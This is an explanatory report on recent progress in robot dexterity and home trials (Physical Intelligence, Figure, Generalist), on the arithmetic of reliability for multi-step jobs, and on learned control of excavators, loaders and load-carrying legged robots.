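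Physical Intelligence got these results with under nine hours of data for most tasks and made no special attempt to raise success rates, for example with reinforcement learning. It also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. Several hours of demonstrations are therefore enough for a hard task only if the model has already learned from a lot of other robot data.

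Two of the failures were due more to the robot's hands than to learning. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the company considered peeling an orange with it physically impossible. But pincer grippers were enough for the key and sock tasks, which Holson had expected to require hands with many fingers, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

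The tasks were also narrower than their names suggest. In the videos, the robot turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspect that the company trained it on those locks. They found no demonstration with any other lock.

### Hammers, screwdrivers and the second list

Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* in January 2026, because robots had finished nearly all of the first list about 15 months earlier than he expected. Several depend on speed. A robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, throw a yo-yo, and drive a nail flush with the wood using a standard hammer. Others have many stages, such as frying an egg and sliding it onto a plate unbroken, or taking a bag of rubbish out of its bin, through a door, down some steps and out to the kerb. The fingertip tasks are opening a granola bar, finding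 page 67 in a paperback while holding it, and sorting a hand of poker cards. A robot is allowed 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet, a limit based on how long Holson took.

Around the beginning of September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks. Robots had solved most of the first list in half that time. The lack of entries is weaker evidence than failed attempts would be, because companies may have worked on other things. Later that month, Figure's robots made beds in unfamiliar homes, which is close to one of the bronze tasks. But Holson's bed has two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows, and Figure tested only pillows and a comforter.

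Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids broke sprint records in August but struggled to hammer nails. This is probably due in part to how these policies work. At 50 commands a second, a hammer head moving at five metres a second travels ten centimetres between commands, and much further between chunks, so camera images arrive too late to correct the end of the swing. The blow also twists the handle in the gripper, and a person steering the robot remotely usually can't feel that, so good demonstrations are hard to record.

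Robots have done much better with knives, sponges, spray bottles and keys. The sandwich task was a real test of knife skills, because the robot had to scoop up peanut butter and spread it without tearing the bread. There is less evidence on the tools of the building trades. Neither of Holson's lists includes a screwdriver, drill or wrench, and Rivière and Denain do not credit any autonomous robot with using one. Factory machines have long driven screws, but a fixture holds each part in place for them.

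A robot using these tools on a building site would face problems that don't arise in spreading peanut butter, so success with a butter knife is little evidence that it could handle them. A drill can twist out of the robot's grip when the bit catches. In a tight space, the robot has to take a wrench off the bolt and put it back on after every part-turn, often where no camera can see the bolt head.

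### Epoch AI's verdicts

Rivière and Denain rated 11 manipulation tasks on their five-stage scale. The table shows their ratings for the five tasks most relevant to precise handling and tool use.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Strongest evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | One robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each | Any attempt at the full task, which needs flexible cables in a cramped case |
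| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A Berkeley robot held one type of plank in position | Tool use, screws and brackets; a person drove the screws |
| Insert small objects such as keys or earphones | Significant limits in lab | Robots put earphones in their case, turned keys and threaded laces, the last with 83% success | New objects, and speed, since robots took three to five times as long as people |
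| Cook a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad | Early research | A robot grilled meat at about 60% of human speed; others made a sandwich and an omelette | Any pasta or salad, and learning a new recipe from a few demonstrations |
| Clean a kitchen after a meal | Significant limits in lab | Figure's robot loaded and started a dishwasher; Physical Intelligence's wiped counters and washed a pan | One robot that does the whole job |

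The most impressive result with cables came from outside the laboratory, at the battery maker CATL, which uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Those connectors are easy to reach, so the assessment for PC cases stayed low despite this result.

Of the other six tasks, picking mixed goods in warehouses had reached production. Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom and sorting packages counted as validated in the lab, while watering plants and taking out the rubbish still had significant limits. The variety of objects matters in folding laundry. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

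In April 2026 the start-up Generalist announced GEN-1, a model it said had reached "production-level success rates", according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* puts the success rate at 99% on repeated, precise tasks such as folding boxes, packing smartphones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, after one hour of data from the specific robot used. Rivière and Denain marked precise insertion down partly because reliability was low or unclear, a reason that now looks out of date for repeated work with the same objects. Their other reason still applies, because packing the same phone thousands of times doesn't show that a robot could handle an unfamiliar key.

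Robots have also improved at kitchen work. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can carry out multi-stage tasks with various kitchen appliances in places it was not trained in. Poor transfer had held back kitchen cleaning, and this helps, but cleaning a whole kitchen after a meal is a longer job. Nobody had claimed Holson's fried-egg challenge by September, which fits the low verdict on cooking.

### Work in unfamiliar homes

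In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested humanoids there running a new model, Helix 2.5. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure had trained the model on all three tasks, but in other places and with other objects, so the experiment tested whether those skills would carry over to new homes.

Figure tested its humanoid robot in 30 homes under rules fixed in advance, using one unchanged version of the model for each task, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To tidy up, the robot had to put all of 13 to 15 toys into a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. It had up to three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners were within an inch of each other. To make the bed, it had to move the pillows and both corners of the comforter to the top third and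 leave the fabric smooth. A run counted as a failure if the robot only partly succeeded or if a person stepped in for safety.

Figure's robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in what 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes as a blind evaluation. The margin of error would be about five percentage points either way if the trials were independent, but it is somewhat wider because the trials averaged 14 per home and those in the same home resemble each other. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of film from the homes. That averages 34 seconds per trial, far too short for the tasks involving beds and baskets of toys, so the film must leave out much of the test.

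Figure trained a second model on the same task data but without Index, the company's collection of recorded human behaviour. This model succeeded in only 9% of trials. Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that Figure collects Index through a smartphone app and wearable cameras, with more than 86,000 people taking part each week and about 35 minutes of new video arriving every second. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, or 18 million a year if the rate holds.

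This comparison is the best evidence so far for Figure's plan to train robots on video of people, which Brooks expected to fail because video leaves out touch. The second model, however, started from random numbers, whereas the previous version, Helix 02, had started from a pretrained vision-language model. The test therefore shows that human video is much better than no pretraining, but not whether the same effort spent on robot recordings would have worked better. The three tasks were also fairly forgiving, since a clumsy grip that would break an egg doesn't damage a towel or a soft toy.

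Helix 02 needed data from the place where it was going to work. With half as much task data, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate across 30 homes it had never been in, 爱范儿 reports. A household would still find that rate, 56%, poor. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

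Bedroom tidying would probably stay at "validated in lab" on Epoch AI's scale because, although the homes were real, the work was a test and the company had laid out the toys.

### Learning from one demonstration

Helix 2.5 had trained on its three tasks beforehand, but GEN-1.5, which Generalist presented on August 20, 2026, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The company calls this physical prompting. GEN-1.5 takes in a recording of the movement and tries to produce the same result without any change to its network, just as a language model can pick up a pattern from an example in its prompt.

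The demonstration can come from a person using a pair of hand-held grippers or from an earlier run by a robot. According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, a recording from a simulator or even bare human hands in front of the robot's cameras can also work.

GEN-1.5 averaged a 59% success rate on ten simple tasks, such as opening a zip or taking a banknote out of a wallet. Fine-tuning on about five minutes of data, some 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. Physical Intelligence used about 100 times as much data for the sock, but opening a zip is a much easier job. Wired reporters who watched the robots found them inconsistent, and Generalist agreed that skills picked up from a prompt are less reliable than trained ones.

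Generalist says it did not deliberately include the ten tasks in the pretraining data, but the more than half a million hours of recordings very likely contained similar movements. Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) reports that the recordings came from homes, warehouses and factories, and that the robot could use tools it had not encountered before, such as a brush and a dustpan.

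GEN-1.5 can hold only 30 seconds of past images and movements in memory. Longer demonstrations won't fit, which helps explain why the tasks last a few seconds. But in a live demo the robot joined two examples, opening a pencil case and then taking out the money inside.

Another start-up, Skild AI, claimed in August 2026 that its S1 model can complete a new task of up to ten minutes after one video demonstration, Understanding AI reports. Reliably learning a ten-minute task from one video would be far more useful than learning to work a zip, but nobody can compare the claim with Generalist's without a success rate on named tasks.

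Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers new backgrounds "basically" a solved problem for his company. As an example of what remains hard, he described a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given one with buckles. Transferring skills to a different robot is another problem. *RDT2*, a 2026 paper, describes a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a portable hand-held device. The model is meant to control different robot arms without new training for each one. If that works well, data collected for one robot could still be used after that robot is replaced.

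### Long jobs and recovery from errors

Most of these tasks take a person a few minutes at most, while fitting a kitchen takes days. If a job has k steps, each with a chance p of success, and a single failure ruins it, the job succeeds with probability pᵏ. A 20-step job with a 95% chance of success at each step succeeds 36% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, the robot must succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time. Demonstrating a failure rate that low for one step would take around 6,000 consecutive attempts without a failure.

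Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's January 2026 dishwasher demonstration as the longest and most complex task that, to its knowledge, a humanoid had completed autonomously. The robot carried out 61 actions in four minutes. If each action had a 95% chance of success and the robot couldn't recover from failures, it would complete the whole sequence about 4% of the time. A 50% chance of completing it would require a 98.9% success rate per action. A single film can't show whether the robot was that reliable, recovered from slips, or needed many takes.

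Retrying failed steps changes these numbers a great deal. The table gives the chance of finishing a 20-step job if the robot notices every failure, can put things back as they were, and has the same chance of success on each try.

| Success per try | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

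A robot that fails one time in ten but can retry each step twice completes more steps than a robot that fails one time in a hundred without retries. This is one reason slow robots can still be useful, provided the job leaves time for more attempts.

Real robots miss some of their failures and can't repair others. Let d be the share of failures that the robot both notices and can put right, and suppose it may retry as often as it likes. The chance s of eventually completing a step is then p + (1 − p)ds, because a repaired failure puts the robot back where it started. Solving for s gives

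s = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p at 95% and d at 90%, a 20-step job succeeds 90% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires a d of about 99%. A robot with mediocre movements can therefore do long jobs well, but only if it catches nearly all its mistakes and hardly any of them are the kind that can't be undone, such as a cracked egg or a stripped screw.

The formula also assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. But some failures recur, for example when the policy never trained on that kind of sock. If 1% of steps fail however often the robot tries, a 20-step job can't succeed more than 82% of the time. More varied training data would help with such failures.

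Robots have begun to recover from mishaps without anyone programming them to. A video described by Digitec shows GEN-1 refolding a shirt that someone had moved and picking up car parts again after they slipped. Videos like this show that recovery is possible, but measuring how often the robot catches its failures requires counting the ones it missed as well.

General AI models might be able to check robots' planned movements. Anthropic found that newer models are better at predicting when a movement proposed by a vision-language-action model will fail. But so far, their supervision makes robots slightly worse at tasks they already know.

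Robots also need memory for long jobs. A robot that stops halfway through assembling a cabinet must keep track of which screws are already in. Its sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far too much to feed back into the model, so developers have to compress it. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence turns past observations into text, which gives its most recent model a memory of up to 15 minutes.

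Théophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, is not worried about this. He thinks robotics companies should build skills of five to ten minutes and expects the makers of general AI models to supply the long-term planning. *Understanding AI* doubts that short skills and long-term planning separate so cleanly, because workers often change their plan based on something they learn partway through a small task. For instance, a carpenter who finds that a wall isn't straight will cut the next shelf differently.

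## Experiments on computer control of excavators and other heavy machines

An excavator moves its arm by letting oil into hydraulic cylinders. Each command first shifts a small pilot valve, which shifts the main valve that releases the oil. *Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the arm therefore responds late, does not move in response to very small commands, and reacts differently when it carries a load. Moving one joint also disturbs the others, partly because the cylinders share oil from the same pumps. Two machines of the same class can respond differently, so a controller that works well on one may need new training on another.

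The delay alone is a serious problem. Researchers at ETH Zurich prepared one digging controller for delays of up to 1.2 seconds. In that time, a bucket moving at half a metre a second travels 60 centimetres. The soil's resistance is also hard to measure because the bucket usually has no force sensors. The computer has to estimate the force from the oil pressure in the cylinders, and that pressure also depends on the weight of the arm and its load.

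### A controller that digs out boulders

Much of the research uses ETH Zurich's HEAP, a 12-tonne Menzi Muck walking excavator with added sensors and computer-controlled valves. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025), Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues trained a controller for an excavator of the same model to pick boulders out of the ground with an ordinary digging bucket.

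About six times a second, the policy receives the position, speed and estimated torque of the arm's joints, the position of the bucket, and its own previous command. It also receives 20 points on the surface of the rock, measured by a laser scanner on the cab.

The policy outputs five speeds, one each for turning the cab, moving the boom, moving the stick (the outer part of the arm), extending the stick, and tilting the bucket.

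The policy receives a reward of 20 points for lifting the rock clear of the soil with the bucket curled around it. It also receives small rewards for partial progress, up to 0.075 points a step for having the rock in the bucket, because otherwise it would rarely succeed and would have little to learn from. It loses points for jerky commands, for moving the bucket faster than 0.6 metres a second, and for turning the cab while digging. An attempt ends early if the policy drops the rock or drags the whole machine along the ground.

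**Soil.** Simulating every grain would take too long, so the simulator uses a formula from the 1960s called the fundamental equation of earth-moving. If nothing is piled on the surface, its usual form is

F = w(γd²N₁ + cdN₂ + adN₃)

where F is the resisting force, w the width of the bucket, d its depth, and γ the weight of a cubic metre of soil. The cohesion c measures how strongly the soil sticks together, and a how strongly it sticks to steel. The three N factors depend on friction and on the angle of the blade. Take a bucket one metre wide at a depth of ten centimetres. With the team's values for hard soil, γd²w is 210 newtons and cdw is 10,500. In their soft soil c and a are zero, so only the weight term remains. A scoop that works in soft ground can therefore stall in hard ground.

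Training began with rocks placed right in front of the bucket in soft soil. Whenever the policy succeeded in more than 80% of its last thousand attempts, the simulator made the task harder, first by enforcing a proper digging angle, then by varying the soil, and then by moving the rock around. Training took about eight years of simulated experience in total.

The simulator left out the hydraulics. On the real machine, conventional controllers turned the five commanded speeds into valve currents. Each simulated attempt also included a random delay of up to 1.2 seconds, so the policy had to learn to cope with a machine that responds slowly. A person starts each dig by clicking on the target rock in the camera image, and software then tracks the rock.

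An operator with about 300 hours of excavator experience did the same tasks. The table shows success rates, and the policy's rate in each row is based on ten real trials.

| Rock and soil | Policy in simulation | Policy on the real machine | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, soft | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large, soft | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small, hard | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large, hard | 88% | 60% | 70% |
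| All | 94% | 70% | 83% |

The operator's lead was five rocks in 40. With so few trials, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so the policy might be nearly as good as this operator or much worse. Three hundred hours is also only about two months of full-time work, and a veteran might have done better.

The large drop from simulation in hard soil is easier to interpret, because most of the failures came from poor visibility, especially when the bucket or arm hid a small rock from the sensors on the cab. The operator remembered where the rock was. A camera on the arm might help, as wrist cameras do on household robots, if it could be kept free of mud.

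The computer arguably had an advantage over the person in sensing force, because the person judged the soil by sight alone. When the joint torques rose, the policy dragged the bucket along the surface, which nobody had programmed it to do, on a path about 40% longer than in soft soil.

### Moving the bucket accurately through the air

To dig precisely, a computer must control the bucket's position accurately. Egli and Hutter (2022), in *A General Approach for the Automation of Hydraulic Excavator Arms*, recorded about 100 minutes of HEAP's movements and trained a neural network to predict how the arm responds to commands. They then trained a control policy using this network as a simulator. The policy followed paths more accurately than a commercial grading controller that experts had tuned by hand. The comparison is relevant because grading means scraping ground to a smooth, specified shape,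 but it did not include a human operator.

Nan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control via Online Learning*, did without the separate simulator and trained a policy on the excavator itself in about two and a half hours. Both of their networks start with random settings. One, the model f, predicts how the arm will move, and the other, the policy π, chooses the commands:

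xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and uₜ = π(xₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the state of the arm, u the valve commands and r the path the arm should follow. The machine attempts ten movements of five seconds each. The computer then corrects the model wherever its predictions were wrong, and uses the model to work out how a small change in the policy would have altered the movement. A change Δu in one command has the effect

Δxₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)Δxₜ + BΔuₜ

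where A describes how the arm's present state affects its next one, B how the commands affect it, and K how the policy reacts to a change in the state. Chaining these steps together gives the effect of each command on the error over the whole movement. The computer therefore knows roughly which way to adjust the policy, while ordinary reinforcement learning has to find out by trying many random variations. By Nan and colleagues' figures, Egli and Hutter's method took 8,000 rounds of training with 1.67 simulated hours in each, or about 18 months of movement.

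After 180 rounds, the bucket followed random curves with an average error of 2.7 centimetres. In another run, the researchers put boulders of different weights in the gripper without giving the computer this information. After one switch to a heavier rock, the error doubled, then returned to about its old level within five rounds, or roughly four minutes of movement. That is impressive without recalibration, but an excavator's load changes with every scoop, so a controller for real digging would have to adjust in seconds.

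Canales and colleagues cut the training time further on a similar 11.5-tonne machine. They trained five networks to predict the arm's movement from the past 0.6 seconds of positions, speeds and commands. This history lets the networks account for unmeasured oil pressures. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer uses the networks to test 3,000 random command sequences, each covering the next 1.2 seconds. It combines the sequences, giving the most weight to the best, then carries out only the first command of the result and plans again.

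Canales and colleagues compared their results with those of the earlier controllers. Each error in this table is the average distance from a target point that moves along the path on a fixed schedule.

| Controller | Movement data from the real machine | Average speed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egli and Hutter | 100 minutes | 20 cm/s | 2.8 cm |
| Nan and colleagues | 150 minutes | 52 cm/s | 4.5 cm |
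| Canales and colleagues | 20 minutes | 28 cm/s | 2.7 cm |
| Canales and colleagues | 60 minutes | 27 cm/s | 2.0 cm |

The table shows how much less practice the newest method needs. It doesn't rank the methods by accuracy, because Nan and colleagues recorded their larger error at about twice the speed.

A bucket that runs a little late can still leave a perfectly smooth surface. Canales and colleagues therefore also trained controllers that ignore the schedule and earn a reward of

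ρΔφ · exp(−c²/σ²)

for progress Δφ along the path, less some penalties. The constant ρ sets how much progress is worth. The exponential factor shrinks as the error c grows. When c equals σ, progress earns 37% of its full value, and at twice that error it earns about 2%, so rushing doesn't pay. After an hour of training, one such controller followed long paths at an average of 75 centimetres a second while staying within 0.7 centimetres of them on average. All this happened in the air. The researchers leave contact with soil to future work, and no operator attempted the same paths.

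### Filling buckets and loading trucks

Bulk digging requires less precision, since a bucket that enters a gravel pile ten centimetres too far to the left still comes up full. Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) had an excavator loading trucks by itself in the late 1990s. NREC's *Autonomous Loading System* reports that it worked about as fast as an expert operator. Since speed was not the obstacle, such machines must have spread slowly for other reasons, such as cost, safety or the trouble of setting them up at each new site.

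In *An autonomous excavator system for material loading tasks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested Baidu's Autonomous Excavator System on compact and standard excavators that loaded trucks, handled waste, picked up rocks, removed piles and dug trenches. They report 24 hours of operation per human intervention and an hourly output close to an experienced operator's. Global Construction Review gives 67.1 cubic metres an hour for a compact excavator handling wet and dry material. These results describe moving material and don't establish how accurately the machine cut trenches.

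In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation*, Egli, Terenzi and Hutter (2024) at ETH used the same earth-moving formula as the boulder project and varied the simulated soil widely. On a 12-tonne excavator, the resulting controller adapted to many kinds of soil without measuring their properties and helped to dig a complete trench. They call its performance competitive with a professional operator's. However, the controller was good at only one job. When Grütter and colleagues tried this type of digging policy on boulders in simulation, it succeeded with 86% of small rocks in soft soil but none of the large rocks in hard soil.

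Several other studies compared computers with simpler methods or with nothing at all:

- Yajima, Katsuma and colleagues, in *Soil-Adaptive Autonomous Excavation*, estimated the density of the soil and searched for an efficient digging path. In field tests in soft soil, this improved efficiency by 27.7% over fixed settings.
- Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Target Selection to Digging*, had a scaled-down hydraulic excavator choose each new digging spot as the pile changed shape. It completed three runs of five scoops.
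- In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained in simulation filled a real loader's bucket in all 25 trials, ten in wet sand and 15 in stone.

After 25 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12% by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a loader that takes a scoop every minute would fail about seven times an hour.

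Underground mines use low, long loaders to scoop up blasted rock. *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a test on a small-scale model loader with a 30-kilogram bucket. The test compared two learned controllers with a person steering remotely and a system of fixed rules. In rock of mixed sizes, only the person and the better learned controller loaded successfully every time. That controller did best overall, though the person loaded slightly more of the mixed rock. The rule-based system sometimes failed to detect that it had hit the pile, so it did not start to scoop. A person steering remotely is a lower standard for comparison than a skilled driver in the seat of a full-size loader.

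### Precise surfaces, trenches and buried pipes

HEAP's best-known precise digging predates most of these learned controllers. In 2020 it shaped a two-sided embankment with an average error of three centimetres, then an S-shaped one with an average error of five, moving 30 cubic metres of soil for the second. *HEAP* (Jud, Kerscher and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A planner chose where to dig, where to dump and how hard to push, and other programs worked out the joint movements. The accuracy depended partly on unusual hardware. According to Construction Management, ETH replaced all 14 hydraulic cylinders in the chassis so the machine could hold itself steady.

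An average error of three centimetres is good enough for much landscaping, but close to a gas pipe the worst error matters more, and it can be several times larger. In Canales and colleagues' tests after an hour of training, the average distance from the path was under a centimetre but the largest was between four and about five centimetres, even with no soil to push the bucket aside. Egli, Terenzi and Hutter's controller can keep the bucket above a set depth, but this protects a pipe only if the drawings show its position correctly.

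*ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model with about 25 million parameters that can dig, dump, move the arm, and back away after striking a hidden rock or pipe that the drawings don't show. The model learned the first three skills from 450,000 simulated demonstrations by other computer controllers. For the fourth, people steered the simulated machine away from obstacles 2,000 times, which took about three hours. On a real Menzi Muck excavator, ExT carried out complete digging cycles about as well as specialised controllers, but the study did not compare it with human operators.

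The policy detects a hidden object when the arm stalls. This is fine for a rock but not for a pipe, because the bucket has already hit it. People who dig near pipes usually expose them by hand or with a vacuum, and none of these experiments tests a machine on that kind of work.

Removing unwanted objects is an easier problem because hitting them does no harm. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes a control policy for a Hitachi excavator, trained in a simulator that models the ground as particles. Grütter and colleagues had considered such simulators too slow for large-scale training. The Hitachi policy needs far fewer decisions because it sets only four numbers for each scoop, which a fixed program turns into a bucket path.

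### Stones, logs and a loader on two wheels

With a two-fingered gripper in place of its bucket, HEAP can also build dry stone walls from irregular stones. Grütter and colleagues explain that such systems need an accurate three-dimensional model of each stone to plan a firm grip and find a place for it in the wall. Modelling every stone suits slow, careful building, but it would be a poor way to clear a field of muddy boulders, because the machine only has to pick up each boulder once.

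A log pile calls for something in between, because the crane grabs whole bundles and every grab disturbs the rest. Sideris, Bessai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grasp Targeting from Point Clouds for Log Pile Clearing*, trained a network in simulation to choose where a forestry crane should place its grapple. The network scored every visible point and picked the best, and a conventional program did the lifting and carrying. A comparison version that output a single position often failed because it averaged the possible targets. If there were good logs at both ends of the rack, it aimed at the gap between them. In three training runs, it cleared 33, 0 and 0 of 100 simulated piles, while the main version cleared 98, 98 and 99.

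The researchers then tried several methods on a real crane, using one pile of about 200 logs in each of three shapes.

| Method | Share of logs moved to the trailer | Share of grabs that delivered at least one log |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule: take from the top | 80.4% | 79.6% |
| Imitation learning | 93.8% | 65.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 83.6% |

Imitation learning left the fewest logs behind but wasted a third of its grabs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a mill's time relative to the cost of sending someone to pick up the last few logs. Each method was tested on only three piles, too few to be confident of the ranking, and no crane operator took part.

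*Reinforcement Learning Control for Autonomous Hydraulic Material Handling Machines with Underactuated Tools* (Spinelli, Egli and colleagues, 2024) tested a controller for a material handler, a machine like an excavator with a tool that swings freely from the arm. In the test, the controller was more accurate than an inexperienced operator, with less swinging of the tool, and was competitive with an experienced professional.

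In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) made a five-tonne John Deere loader balance on its two front wheels, using control policies trained entirely in simulation. The loader rocks back and forth at full speed until it tips up, then drives, spins and lands softly. It got up onto two wheels in 34 of 37 attempts. All three failures came when the arm was higher than it had ever been in training.

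The team compared the policies with model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans ahead using equations for the machine. Both could balance the loader, but only the learned policy could drive it over bumps 75 centimetres high. Few human drivers can do such stunts. The experiment involved no digging, but it matters for ordinary work because a policy trained in simulation could control a heavy hydraulic machine at its limits, where mistakes risk serious damage. The team fitted a bar behind the loader and wheels on its bucket to protect it if it tipped too far.

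### A humanoid in the driver's seat

A humanoid that could use ordinary levers and pedals could in principle drive any unmodified excavator. In the closest recent trial, reported in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a person used a headset and pedals to steer a small Unitree G1 humanoid through building tasks, none of which involved operating a machine. The robot succeeded every time at carrying tools and 80% of the time at painting a surface, but took much longer than a person working by hand.

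Lorentz and colleagues' loader shows why few engineers are rushing to have humanoid robots drive heavy machines. Its joysticks already send electronic signals, so the team intercepted them and sent commands from an ordinary laptop instead. A humanoid would have to produce the same signals by pushing the joysticks, which would add its own delays and errors to those of the hydraulics, and it would still need a policy for digging. Older machines with purely hydraulic controls need new valves, as ETH's did, but a contractor has to fit those only once. Companies such as Bedrock Robotics likewise add computers and sensors to existing excavators. A humanoid driver would make more sense for someone who rents a different old machine every week, or who wants the driver to climb down afterwards and work with a shovel.

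## Trials of robots that carry loads over rough ground

The US military spent about ten years trying to build a legged robot that could carry loads such as ammunition or cement up hillsides without roads. In 2005 Boston Dynamics, with money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, built BigDog, a four-legged machine with a petrol engine that carried about 150 kilograms on flat ground. Its successor, the Legged Squad Support System or LS3, carried 181 kilograms (400 pounds) over terrain that wheeled and tracked vehicles cannot cross, according to the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. It could reportedly operate for up to 24 hours, according to VOA.

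Marines took LS3 on patrols during a Pacific exercise in the summer of 2014. It crossed rugged ground and responded to commands, but its engine sounded like a lawnmower and would have given away their position (Seck, 2015, *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo Mule Due to Noise Concerns*). It was also unclear how to repair it if it broke, or how to fit it into a patrol. The Marines then tried Spot, a smaller electric robot that was quiet enough but carried only about 40 pounds (18 kilograms) and needed a person to steer it. By December 2015 both robots were in storage.

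Electric motors have since solved the noise problem, and trained policies have largely replaced hand-written walking programs. But most loads in recent published experiments weigh a few kilograms.

### How a robot learns to walk with a load

In *Beyond Robustness* (2025), Chang, Nai and colleagues trained a Unitree Go2, a robot dog that weighs about 15 kilograms, to carry objects that roll or slide on its back. They used a typical version of the current training method. The simulator ran 8,192 copies of the robot at once on stairs, slopes, scattered blocks and rough ground. Each attempt lasted up to 20 seconds and ended early if the robot fell or lost its load. The simulator also varied the physics at random, so the policy could not rely on any one set of conditions.

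| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Weight of the load | Almost nothing to 8 kg |
| Friction coefficient of the load | 0.001 to 0.2 |
| Friction coefficient of the ground | 0.05 to 1.25 |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% of normal |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 10 milliseconds |

Every 15 seconds the simulator also pushed the robot in a random direction. A policy that works under all these conditions has a good chance of working on a real robot, whose true properties probably lie within the simulated ranges. The paper's settings imply about 1.8 billion time steps of practice at 50 a second, or a little over 13 months of walking.

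As in the common recipe for robot hands, a teacher with access to the simulator's hidden facts trained first, and a student then learned to manage with the real robot's sensors. The Go2 had only joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body. One network compressed what the teacher knew about the ground, the forces on the feet and the state of the motors into 32 numbers, called z, and the policy used them to choose its movements. The student received only the last 15 sensor readings, covering 0.3 seconds, and learned to produce numbers zˢ that matched the teacher's. Its training minimised the average of

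‖zˢ − z‖²

which is the squared distance between the two sets of numbers. Another network used the same readings to estimate the load's position, speed, weight and friction. This is possible because a load leaves traces in the joints. If a heavy ball rolls to the left, for example, the left legs sag slightly more than the policy intended. Finally, the student practised with its own estimates, since even small errors in them would lead to different movements from the teacher's.

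In simulation, the finished policy steadied the robot after a slippery seven-kilogram box landed on its back. Under a policy that had trained with loads but treated them as random disturbances, the robot tilted further and further. The new method had no clear advantage on slopes of 26 degrees. The real robot crossed a soft step with a four-kilogram lead ball rolling on its back, but Chang and colleagues give no success rate for this task.

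### Loose boxes on slopes and steps

In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) did count the failures. They stacked loose boxes on a flat board with no raised edges, fixed to a Go2's back. The robot again had no sensor for the load.

A robot that keeps strictly to its commanded speed will shake the boxes off, while one that only protects the boxes will hardly move. Ordinary training fixes a compromise between the two goals in advance. Namura and colleagues instead calculated separately how much each action helped with walking (A_move) and with keeping the boxes in place (A_load), then combined them:

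A = wA_load + (1 − w)A_move

The researchers trained a single policy on the whole range of compromises by drawing a new w between 0 and 1 for each attempt and giving it to the policy as an input. A second network then learned to set w about 12 times a second, based on the robot's movements. During one crossing of a 44% (24-degree) slope, it set w at 0.5 to 0.7 as the robot started on the flat, about 0.8 uphill and about 0.9 downhill. The robot's back stayed within about seven degrees of level.

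The table compares this method with a policy trained on one fixed compromise. Each figure comes from ten trials in which the robot went up and down the obstacle. The boxes weighed about 3.5 kilograms in total.

| Obstacle | Two boxes, fixed | Two boxes, adjustable | Three boxes, fixed | Three boxes, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% slope | 60% | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 44% slope | 50% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
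| 16 cm step | 90% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 20 cm step | 60% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| All | 65% | 87.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

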